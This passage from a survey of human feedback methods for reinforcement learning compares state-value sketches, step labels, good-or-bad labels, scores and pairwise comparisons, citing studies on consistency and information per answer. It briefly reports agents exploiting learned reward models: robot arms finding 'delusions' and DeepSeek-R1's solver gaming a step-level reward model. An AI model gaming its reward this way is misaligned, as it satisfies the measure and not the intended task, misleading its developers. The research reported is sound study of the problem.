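A ranking doesn't show how far apart states are in value, so the spacing comes from the mapping function. This matters less when the values are used as potentials, because even badly spaced potentials leave the best policy unchanged, though they can still slow learning. At a discount factor of 0.9, a step forward earns a positive F only if the value rises by more than a ninth, so moving from 0.80 to 0.85 earns −0.035. Standing still at 0.80 would earn −0.08, so the step is still better, but the smaller the difference, the more experience an agent may need to detect it.

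The teacher's answers may also be wrong. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) asks a person which of two states she prefers, arranges these comparisons as a knockout tournament, and sets a probability that the weaker state wins. A tournament among 16 states needs only 15 answers to find a favourite, but it leaves much of the order below that favourite unknown.

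### Drawing a curve of progress

The largest experiments with anything like state-value judgements come from DeepMind. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had people draw a curve over a video of a robot arm to show how far the task had progressed at each moment, from 0 to 1, where 1 meant success. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way, far more than by labelling them one by one.

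Annotators drew a graded curve for each video. They mostly agreed on which moments were better than others but often disagreed on the overall height of the curve, so the researchers trained the reward model mainly on how the frames ranked. When a curve put one frame more than 0.2 above another in the same video, the model had to score that frame at least 0.1 higher. Frames above 0.85 counted as successes, and the model had to score them at least 0.9 and all other frames at most 0.7.

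About 900 sketched videos of lifting a block and 1,200 of stacking one on another were enough to score an archive of robot recordings made for various purposes. The agents learned from this archive without practising on the robot. In ten trials per condition, they lifted basic blocks 80% of the time and stacked them 60% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 50% and 40%. In a separate test, a robot learned within eight hours to insert a USB key more than 80% of the time. It started from 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 sketches during training.

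Cabi and colleagues used predicted progress directly as reward, yet their arms didn't hover, probably because of how long the attempts lasted. Each attempt ran for 20 seconds, or 200 steps, and continued after success. With 100 steps left, an arm that hovers at a score of 0.7 collects 70. An arm that takes 20 steps to lift the block and then holds it at a score of 1 collects 14 during the lift and 80 afterwards, for a total of 94. Rewarding position works if the agent can stay in the best position and keep collecting reward.

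Early agents found undesired behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly, which the researchers called "delusions". People sketched recordings of that behaviour, and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. Sketching also suits fewer tasks than the other kinds of feedback. Cabi and colleagues expect it to work badly where speed matters, and for cyclical movement such as walking, because no single moment of a stride is further along than the rest. Their success rates show that sketches can train a real robot. However, they compared different archives and learning algorithms but not different kinds of feedback, so it remains unclear whether good-or-bad signals would have worked as well with less human effort.

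### Checking each step of a solution

People who check a mathematical solution line by line also give feedback before the attempt is over, but they judge whether each step is correct rather than how promising the solution is so far. Suppose a language model has to multiply 17 by 24. It first writes 17 × 24 = 24 × 17, which is correct but brings it no closer to the answer, and then 17 × 20 = 350, which is wrong. A checker would approve the first line and reject the second. The first line hardly changes the value of the half-finished solution, and the second may not lower it much if the model usually rereads its work and corrects it. A step label is therefore closer to a good-or-bad label for an action than to a judgement of state value. An engineer can estimate the value without a person, by letting the model finish the solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer.

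Early results favoured labelling each step of a solution over labelling only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used both kinds of label to train models that pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on people's step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final-answer labels. Neither model was used to train the one that wrote the solutions.

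Solvers, however, have been trained more on final answers than on judgements of each step. DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers, and the *DeepSeek-R1* report lists reward models for single steps among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, manual labels were too costly to scale up, and the solver learned to exploit the reward model. These objections mostly concern automated judges, so they leave the quality of human step labels untested. They do show that rewarding final answers is hard to improve on where a program can check the answers without human labelling.

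Partial credit seems to help in training robots, whose progress is harder to check. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to score videos of whole attempts at three simulated tasks, either as success or failure or by how far the robot got. Robots trained on the model's progress scores improved almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, while those trained on the model's success-or-failure labels did much worse. The simulator's signal was also success or failure, so the weakness was in predicting success from video. Five levels of progress worked as well as a continuous scale, and Lee and colleagues chose five because they think people can label them more consistently. But the simulator supplied all the labels in this test, and each task had only three runs.

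Predicting progress gives no good way to use failed attempts, according to RoboPapers' *Robometer*, a summary of another reward model for robots. The model's developers therefore combined progress predictions with comparisons.

### Promising for whom?

The value of a state depends on who acts next, and a teacher judging a still frame may have the wrong agent in mind. Suppose the original rule applies and the arm is a beginner. When it is above the button, it pushes down one time in ten and otherwise knocks the box off the table. That state is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.2 to the beginner and 11 to an expert. Suppose the arm could instead wedge the box against a wall first, which is slow but safe and worth 6 to either. A teacher who imagines an expert will rate the state above the button higher, and so steer the beginner to a state where it fails nine times in ten.

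She would be right later on, because once the arm pushes down more than seven times in twelve, the state above the button is worth more than 6, even for this arm. A teacher who rates states for the agent as it is now therefore has to keep revising her ratings as it learns. She also has to have watched it act, so judging at a glance loses some of its appeal. Ratings for an expert stay valid for longer, and they are the ones that make every right move score 0, but they lead a beginner to break boxes.

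How much harm a wrong rating does depends on how the program uses it. If the rating serves as a potential or a starting value, an error slows learning, but the agent's own experience eventually outweighs it. Knox and Stone wanted the same protection for all their methods, so they required the teacher's influence to fade during training. If the program gives the agent the rating as a plain reward, an error can change which policy is best, and further training won't correct that. The safest use of a state-value judgement therefore requires a reward function in advance, but people usually turn to human feedback because they don't have one.

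## How reliably people answer, and how much each answer tells the agent

A score from 0 to 10 can give the agent more information than "good" or "bad", but people may score less consistently or take longer to answer. Advocates of labels and comparisons suspect that much of the extra detail is noise, while advocates of scores argue that even a noisy score can give the agent more information than a reliable label. Experimenters can test this by asking people the same question twice or in two formats.

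### The most an answer can carry

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An answer with N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits if the teacher never makes a mistake.

| Answer | Possibilities | Most it can carry | Items judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Comparison | 2 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Comparison with "equal" allowed | 3 | 1.6 bits | 2 |
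| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits | 1 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 4 |

The scale a teacher uses to judge a state's value limits how much information the judgement can carry. A ranking of four recordings carries the most information per answer, but the teacher has to watch all four to give it. Scoring the four recordings separately could provide 13.8 bits, and labelling each one good or bad could provide 4, so a ranking provides only slightly more information per recording than labels.

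These ceilings drop when one answer becomes much more common than the others. Once the robot arm has improved so much that the teacher presses "good" 95% of the time, a label carries at most 0.29 bits, even if she never presses the wrong key. A program that asks for comparisons can avoid this by choosing pairs whose outcome it can't predict, though some of those pairs will be near-ties.

### What mistakes cost

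Suppose a teacher has a settled opinion about each clip, half of them good, but presses the wrong key with probability e. Each label then carries

$$I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about her opinion.

| Share of wrong labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per label | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 |

Five wrong labels in a hundred cost almost 30% of the information, because the agent doesn't know which five are wrong.

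Suppose she gives scores instead. Her opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but each score is equally likely to land anywhere from two points too low to two points too high. Ignoring the ends of the scale, every opinion can produce five different scores, which removes log₂ 5, or 2.3, of the original 3.5 bits and leaves about 1.1. The best argument for a fine scale is that her score still gives the agent more information than the 1 bit in a perfect good-or-bad label, even though she gives the score she means only one time in five.

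Rankings lose information in a similar way. A teacher who always finds the best of four attempts but puts the other three in random order conveys 2 bits instead of 4.6.

All these figures measure how well an answer reflects the teacher's own opinion. A teacher who has misunderstood the task can answer consistently and still mislead the agent.

### Ninety people watch a robot press a button

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured consistency on a task much like the robot-arm example. They recorded a real robot arm with a partly trained policy trying to reach and press a green button, then cut the footage into three-second clips of one movement each. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 clips online. Half the workers labelled each movement good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. Nobody told the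 participants this, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed.

The table gives the share of clips on which an average participant repeated her first answer.

| Answer | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score, within one point | 58.2% |
| Score, within two points | 77.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent than labels, but that the difference vanishes if small mismatches are allowed. Their numbers clearly support the first claim, but the second is harder to judge because a wider tolerance also lets in more agreement by chance. If someone picks scores at random from the whole scale, two of her scores will match exactly 9% of the time, within one point 26% of the time and within two points 40% of the time. If she picks at random from only five neighbouring scores, say 5 to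 9, those figures rise to 20%, 52% and 76%, which is close to how consistent the participants were.

A teacher whose scores vary by up to two points around a real opinion shows the same pattern of self-agreement as random scoring, although her scores carry 1.1 bits of information and the random scores carry none.

The figure for labels is just as ambiguous. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, a participant repeats her answer when she is right twice or wrong twice:

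$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.763$$

This gives an error rate of about 14%. If she also uses both labels equally often, each label carries about 0.42 bits. But a participant who presses "good" at random 86% of the time would also give the same label twice on 76% of the clips, and her labels would carry no information. So on favourable assumptions a score carries 1.1 bits and a label 0.42, but the self-agreement figures can't show whether those assumptions hold.

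The participants' standards also shifted. Yu and colleagues compared each person's average on the first hundred clips and the second hundred. It moved noticeably for 33 of the 45 people who gave labels and 41 of the 45 who gave scores, more often up than down. The overall pattern of answers changed by a statistically significant amount for 15 people with labels and 27 with scores. A finer scale makes the same shift easier to detect, so these counts may exaggerate the difference between the formats. Still, the drift that worries critics of scores also affected labels, within half an hour.

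Answers varied even more between people than within one person's answers. On average, a participant's labels followed a significantly different pattern from those of 58% of the others in her group. For scores, the figure was 84%.

Yu and colleagues then correlated each participant's answers with three quantities that learning algorithms try to extract from feedback: the advantage of the action, its value as a share of the total over all actions, and its rank among the available actions. The correlations didn't differ significantly between labels and scores for any of the three (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75). With 45 people per group, this rules out a large difference but not a modest one.

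### STEADY: turning scores into weighted labels

TAMER works poorly if all feedback is zero or above, because the agent can't tell approval from disapproval. Subtracting 5 from every score doesn't solve this if a teacher considers 6 a bad mark. Yu and colleagues designed a filter, STEADY ("Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics"), that finds the line between good and bad marks from each teacher's own scores.

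The program starts by sorting the first 20 scores into two piles, "good" for those above the average and "bad" for the rest. It adds each later score to whichever pile leaves the two further apart, measured by how far, on average, the scores in one pile would have to move to match the other. If a new score lies within three standard deviations of both piles' averages, the program also reduces the overlap by moving the lowest "good" score to the "bad" pile and the highest "bad" score to the "good" pile.

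The pile gives the score its sign, and a second step gives it a weight. Let A be the share of the pile that lies between the averages of the two piles, and B the share between the pile's own average and the new score. The weight is

$$1 + A + B \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - A + B$$

The first version applies to scores that are farther from the other pile than their own pile's average is, and the second applies to scores that are closer. Suppose the "good" pile is bell-shaped with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the "bad" pile averages 3. A 9 then gets a weight of 1.91 and a 6 gets 0.75, so the agent treats the 9 as much stronger approval. But a 5 in the "good" pile gets 0.91, more than the 6, which is very unlikely to be what the designers wanted. The printed formula may contain an error.

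To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scores filtered by STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on labels, 5.12 more than those trained on scores with 5 subtracted, and 4.99 more than those trained on scores split into good and bad at the midpoint. Agents trained with a filter that compared each score with the average of the last 20 did worst, averaging 6.07 points less than those trained with STEADY. All four differences were significant.

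These figures also imply that labels did slightly better than unfiltered scores. So the scores contained something useful that TAMER couldn't use on its own. The experiment doesn't show what it was, because STEADY both gives each teacher her own dividing line and weights her answers, and the researchers didn't test one without the other. If the dividing line produced most of the improvement, then the benefit came mainly from handling personal standards better, and the finer grades mattered less.

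### Bits per film rating

The information that a person's first answer gives about her second is a better measure than self-agreement. It is zero for someone who answers at random, however few scores she uses. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues proposed this measure for film recommendation websites in *How Many Bits Per Rating* (2012). If both answers depend only on the person's unchanged opinion, each gives at least as much information about that opinion as about the other answer. The measured figure is therefore a lower limit on the information one rating gives about her opinion.

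They applied it to an earlier study in which people had rated the same films twice.

| Scale | Most it can carry | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |
| 6 points | 2.6 bits | 0.83 bits |
| 10 points | 3.3 bits | 0.81 bits |

Each answer on a six-level scale carried twice as much information as an answer on a two-level scale. A ten-level scale carried no more than the six-level one, and only a quarter of the most it could carry. These results fit White and colleagues' finding that medium-length scales worked best.

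The 0.42 bits for two-point film ratings is a lower limit, while the 0.42 worked out above for Yu and colleagues' robot labels is an estimate of the full amount, so the match is a coincidence. By Kluver and colleagues' method, with the same favourable assumptions, the robot labels would carry about 0.21 bits. The film figure may be higher because people know their taste in films better than they know what a good arm movement looks like. They may also remember their old ratings, which would inflate the figures for films.

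Kluver and colleagues then used answering times from another study to estimate that a two-point scale gives 0.11 bits per second and a ten-point scale gives 0.19. The ten-point scale therefore kept most of its advantage even though people took longer to answer. But the estimate combines data from two studies, and Kluver and colleagues noted that nobody had yet run an experiment that gave different scales to different people and asked everyone twice.

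### Scores against comparisons: 800 translations

The measurements so far concern answers about one item at a time. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people judge German-to-English machine translations more reliably when they compare them. The question mattered to them because an earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of a shopping site had failed, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

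Sixteen students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and another fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Answer | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| The same scores, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
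| Comparison | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Standardising means subtracting each person's average score and dividing by their standard deviation, which puts strict and lenient students on the same scale. It made different people's scores agree better. Comparisons have no such correction. Students agreed with themselves more when making comparisons than when giving scores, but with so few participants the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.16). They found comparisons only a little easier, rating them 5.7 against 4.8 for scores on a scale where 10 means very easy.

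All of these agreement figures are low, even though the researchers chose pairs that should have been easy to compare. The two items in each pair were similar in length, but an automatic measure scored them very differently on quality.

Scores and comparisons had different sources of disagreement. Agreement on scores improved most when the researchers dropped inconsistent people. The eight most consistent students reached an agreement of 0.51 with standardised scores, against 0.39 for the five most consistent students who made comparisons. Dropping the most disputed translations helped comparisons more, raising agreement to 0.35, against 0.32 for scores. Projects should therefore choose their teachers carefully when collecting scores and their pairs carefully when collecting comparisons.

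Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on the answers and used them to improve a translation system. The system's BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with scores and to 27.8 with comparisons. The gap was almost the same, 28.2 against 27.8, when a program supplied error-free feedback of both kinds. The advantage of scores therefore probably came from the learning method, or from the fact that 800 translations yield 800 scores but only 400 comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues instead see it as evidence that more reliable feedback trains better systems.

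*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements about aesthetic quality, found a modest advantage for comparisons over scores. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. Experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Experts also differed in how often they declared ties when comparing items, from never to up to a quarter of the pairs.

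### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

If people had one opinion and expressed it in different formats, their scores and comparisons would usually agree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this with 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the answers in pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item and converted the scores into preferences, so an answer scored 5 counted as preferred to one scored 4.

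Scores and comparisons disagreed on 59% of the pairs. In most of these cases (45% of all pairs), one format favoured an answer and the other produced a tie. The two formats favoured opposite answers on only 14% of all pairs.

Part of the disagreement must come from the people, since different people did the scoring and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues report that a fourth person who made the same comparisons agreed with the other three 62.7% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, scores and comparisons agree 63% of the time, so switching format reduced agreement about as much as switching to another person. Guesses with the same proportion of ties would agree about 56% of the time, so both figures look poor.

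The comparison between the two figures isn't quite fair, because comparing the combined answers of two groups of three people should give steadier results than comparing three people's combined answers with one person's. But other evidence suggests that the format also has a real effect. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from that period, was tested in both formats, its answers conflicted on 58% of pairs, again mostly because of ties. GPT-4's answers conflicted on 50% of pairs in a much smaller test.

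Bansal and colleagues think that people pay attention to different qualities when they score answers than when they compare them. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them marked the denser one down. The abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people give dense answers higher scores and put more weight on accuracy when comparing, so the study offers no general rule about which qualities matter more in each format.

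Even when people scored two answers side by side, the preferences implied by their scores differed on 58% of pairs from those implied by scores given to each answer alone. So the scores that OpenAI's reviewers give to several replies at once can't substitute for scores given to each reply alone.

The format used for evaluation also affected which trained system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over the original model and the one trained on scores gained 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the system trained on comparisons gained 4.3 points and the one trained on scores gained 5. An experimenter who evaluates only by comparison may therefore favour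 systems trained on comparisons without noticing.

### When comparing beats scoring

Scores are arguably never worse than comparisons, because any two scores show which is higher and hold more information besides. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this argument on seven tasks with 100 crowdworkers each. A random group gave numbers, and the rest saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

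| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, from scores | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
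| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

(Search results and slogans have no correct answer, so their figures show how often people disagreed.)

Comparing two things produced fewer errors than scoring them in every test, because people don't compare by first giving each thing a number. They can see that one circle is bigger without knowing what share of the box either fills. The advantage was large for distances but very small for slogans, and judging a chatbot's reply is probably more like judging a slogan than measuring a circle.

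Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because a comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how precisely each format reveals the underlying qualities of d items after n answers. In their model, every answer contains random noise with variance σ_c² for scores and σ_o² for comparisons. The average squared error with scores is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

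and with comparisons it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where κ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink in the same way as answers accumulate. So the better format depends on the noise in each kind of answer and on the range of quality, and collecting more data won't reverse the result. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

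The formulas give little practical guidance on when to choose comparisons over scores. Since κ is always below 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is above 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if the noise variance of scores is more than 80 times that of comparisons. It guarantees that scores do better only if comparisons are noisier by an even larger factor. Most real tasks will fall in between. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing, which is sensible advice for training agents too.

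For three of their tasks, they also estimated the true numbers from five people's answers in each format. For distances, where scores had been very noisy, using comparisons instead cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, scores were marginally better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

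### How long an answer takes

Comparing was faster per item than scoring throughout Shah and colleagues' study, but their times probably overstate how much faster it was per answer. Each comparison dealt with two items, so the people who compared probably gave half as many answers. If so, judging ages took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per score, and judging slogans took longer per comparison than per score.

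*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that comparisons were faster than scoring on average. Eight people scored how well ten captions described their pictures, and compared ten pairs. Their comparisons agreed 95% of the time, while the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.65. But in at least eight of the ten pairs, the captions' known quality differed by 1.9 points or more on a five-point scale. Differences that large are easy to judge, so the study provides little evidence about how reliably people compare the closely matched outputs that an improving agent produces.

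The same researchers trained one model on about 12,500 scores and another on the same number of comparisons, which they derived from people's average scores. The two models ranked new captions almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.80, so the extra information in a score hardly improved the ranking in this case.

Comparisons are no longer fast when the items are videos, as in White and colleagues' study, because a person can take in two pictures almost at once but not two videos.

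Scoring seems to take only slightly longer than labelling. Yu and colleagues' participants took 29 minutes 22 seconds on average with labels and 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores, a difference of 0.17 seconds per clip. These totals include reading the instructions and any breaks, so they could hide a small difference in the time spent deciding, but an 11-point scale is unlikely to be too slow to use.

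None of these studies asked people to rank three or more items, so the 4.6 bits in a ranking of four is a theoretical maximum, not a measurement. The studies did not measure the information in state-value judgements either, apart from what Cabi and colleagues observed about their annotators' progress curves.

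## Whether the agent needs to know how much better, or only which is better

A perfect ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. The agent needs to know this because it chooses a policy, which leads to different outcomes on different occasions. To choose well, it has to weigh a gain in one case against a loss in another. Advocates of comparisons argue that the agent only has to find the best behaviour, which is at the top of the ranking. That would be enough if the agent chose directly among the outcomes the teacher ranked.

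*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a teacher always values option A at 1. She values option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when she overlooks its merits. B's average value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, but she prefers A in 60% of comparisons. If the reward model gives each option a single score, a Bradley-Terry fit to these comparisons scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

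More comparisons won't help, because A's share of wins depends only on how often B is better. If B's good cases were worth 2 instead of 10, B would average 0.8 and A would be the right choice, but the teacher would give the same answers. Averaging her scores gives 1 for A and 4 for B, which correctly identifies B as better. Good-or-bad labels do this only if she sets the cutoff in the right place. A cutoff of 5 favours B, because she calls B good 40% of the time and A never. A cutoff of 0.5 favours A, because she calls A good every time.

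This assumes that the goal is the best average result. Comparisons favour the option that is usually better, and someone who needs a dependable assistant might reasonably want A.

The problem remains even when the reward model can tell good outcomes from bad ones. The robot arm described earlier can try a quick press, worth 11 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, or wedge the box against a wall first, which is worth 6. Any teacher would rank these outcomes correctly. The quick press is the better choice if it succeeds more than 7 times in 12, but if wedging the box were worth 10, the press would have to succeed more than 11 times in 12. An arm whose quick press succeeds three times in four should therefore use it in the first case and wedge the box in the second, even though the outcomes are ranked the same in both.

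### Reading strength from inconsistent answers

Defenders of comparisons can reasonably reply that people contradict themselves more often on close calls, so how often they do so shows how strong their preferences are. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this idea in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* Their program asks the teacher to compare a new attempt with one fixed attempt many times, then finds the reward gap that would produce the observed share of wins. If the logistic curve describes the teacher's choices, a share of 73% means a gap of 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on these gaps and provably needs no more practice than it would with true rewards. The program also stops asking about attempts whose reward it can already predict.

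The proof assumes that the teacher's choices come from an underlying reward, that the program knows the curve linking reward gaps to choices, and that this curve is never flat. If she always picks the better attempt, the curve is flat and the size of the gaps can't be recovered from her choices. Wang, Liu and Jin show this with a choice between a middling state and a gamble that leads to the best or worst state with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middling and worst states fit her answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. The gamble averages −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, so her answers don't settle whether it is better than the middling state, which is worth 0 under both.

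Not knowing the curve does less damage in their other example. Two different curves explain the same choice probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90.3%, but they disagree about a gamble only if its chance of the best state is between 60% and about 62%. (The printed proof swaps the two probabilities of the gamble, and the example works only when they are swapped back.)

The bigger practical obstacle is that the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Under this curve, a teacher errs about once in 3,000 answers when the gap is 8 and once in 8,100 when it is 9. Nobody will answer the same question thousands of times, and a person who remembers her last answer will probably just repeat it. Teachers also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the teacher picks the better option about 95% of the time whether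 the gap is 8 or 9.

### When no set of scores fits the choices

Real choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that fitting the model then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed choice probabilities. Closeness here is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one set of probabilities predicts another. Pairs that the program asks about more often count for more in the fit.

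The fitted gaps therefore depend on which pairs the program asks people to compare. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 81 to 1 (9 × 9), or almost 99% of the time. No set of scores reproduces all three figures. If the program asks about each pair equally often, the best fit puts A 1.5 points above C. If it never asks people to compare A with C, the gap is 4.4. The order is the same in both fits, but the second gap is almost three times the first, even though people's preferences have not changed.

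Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a simulation. Even with 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the choices broke its assumptions, compared with 2.8 when they didn't. They warn that the model may fit badly when people produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

Larger fitted gaps don't guarantee a more accurate order either. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions. The model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data produced larger gaps than the one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but ordered fewer test pairs correctly (74% against 78%). The researchers attribute this to SHP's better coverage of the differences that mattered in the test.

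### Trade-offs between questions

Training that improves a language model's answers to some questions can make its answers to others worse. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study this with a simplified model in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that a language model already has several methods of answering, such as replying directly or rechecking each step, and that further training only changes which method it uses for which question. They also assume that it can't recognise every question well enough to always pick the ideal method, and that the teacher's comparisons are unlimited and free of error.

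Here is an example built like theirs, with the value of each answer:

| Method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The careful method is best if the model has to use one method throughout, but it comes second on every question. Standard RLHF in effect gives a method one point for each rival it beats on each question, so the direct method gets 4 points and the careful one gets 3.

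Zhao and colleagues prove that a better algorithm can't remove the problem. For any starting model and any way of learning from comparisons, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best possible one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of methods. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how far today's chatbots fall short.

An agent can't always infer how strongly people prefer one answer to another from the noise in their choices. Suppose an answer wins with a probability equal to its share of the pair's total value, which is a Bradley-Terry model. If one question has answers worth 1 and 2, and another has answers worth 10 and 20, the better answer wins with two-to-one odds in both cases. The agent can't tell from these choices that the second question matters ten times as much.

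The researchers' practical concern is that comparisons may discourage a model from rechecking its work. For each of 50 questions, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, choose between them. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. But the test used no human judges, and because both answers were correct, it left out cases in which rechecking corrects a wrong answer.

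Adding a few scores would recover most of what is lost by using rankings alone. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that the loss stays within a constant factor even if the number of scores grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of methods. They suggest that a teacher could flag especially poor answers or say how strong some of her preferences are.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion by a shorter proof. They assume that the developer has consistent preferences over whole models and that the data contain only error-free choices between answers. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, a gain of 100, and another improves the wording of two other answers, a gain of 0.2 each. The developer prefers the first model, although the second wins two of the three comparisons. A developer who cared more about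 wording than medicine would choose the same three answers but prefer the second model. Both developers produce identical data, so no algorithm can always pick the model the developer prefers.

The proof leaves out noise, which Whitfill and Slocum address separately. They point out that almost everyone would choose the answer without the spelling mistake, and almost everyone would choose the one without the dangerous advice, although the stakes are very different. This is a strong objection, because it means that consistency measures how obvious a difference is, not how important it is. They also object that datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so consistency can't be measured. This is weaker, since a reward model can pool answers about similar pairs.

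### Trade-offs between people

The same difficulty arises when the comparisons come from many people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept that enough noisy comparisons from one person would fully reveal her preferences, up to a constant. But a company usually pools a few answers from each of many users.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and people pick the answer they value more 99.3% of the time when the gap is 1. If 60% of users prefer answer X by 0.5 and 40% prefer Y by 1, Y is better on average by 0.1. X still wins 56% of the comparisons because the choice curve flattens as the gap grows, so doubling the strength of someone's preference hardly changes how often she picks her favourite.

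Gölz and colleagues calculate that when each user makes one comparison and people are this consistent, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average value. With noisier people, who choose correctly only 73% of the time at the largest gap, the limit rises to 92%, because their choices reflect the strength of their preferences more closely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that, in general, choice probabilities alone can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average value unless the curve is a straight line.

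### Asking people what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers directly how much better one answer is than another. They had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, though nobody actually paid, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. To make the prices comparable across labellers, they divided each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of those prices. Labellers reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

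The researchers then adapted DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs. Their version makes the gap between two answers match the stated price as closely as possible, by minimising the squared error. On new pairs, its error in predicting prices was 56% smaller than that of ordinary DPO, though ordinary DPO had not trained on prices.

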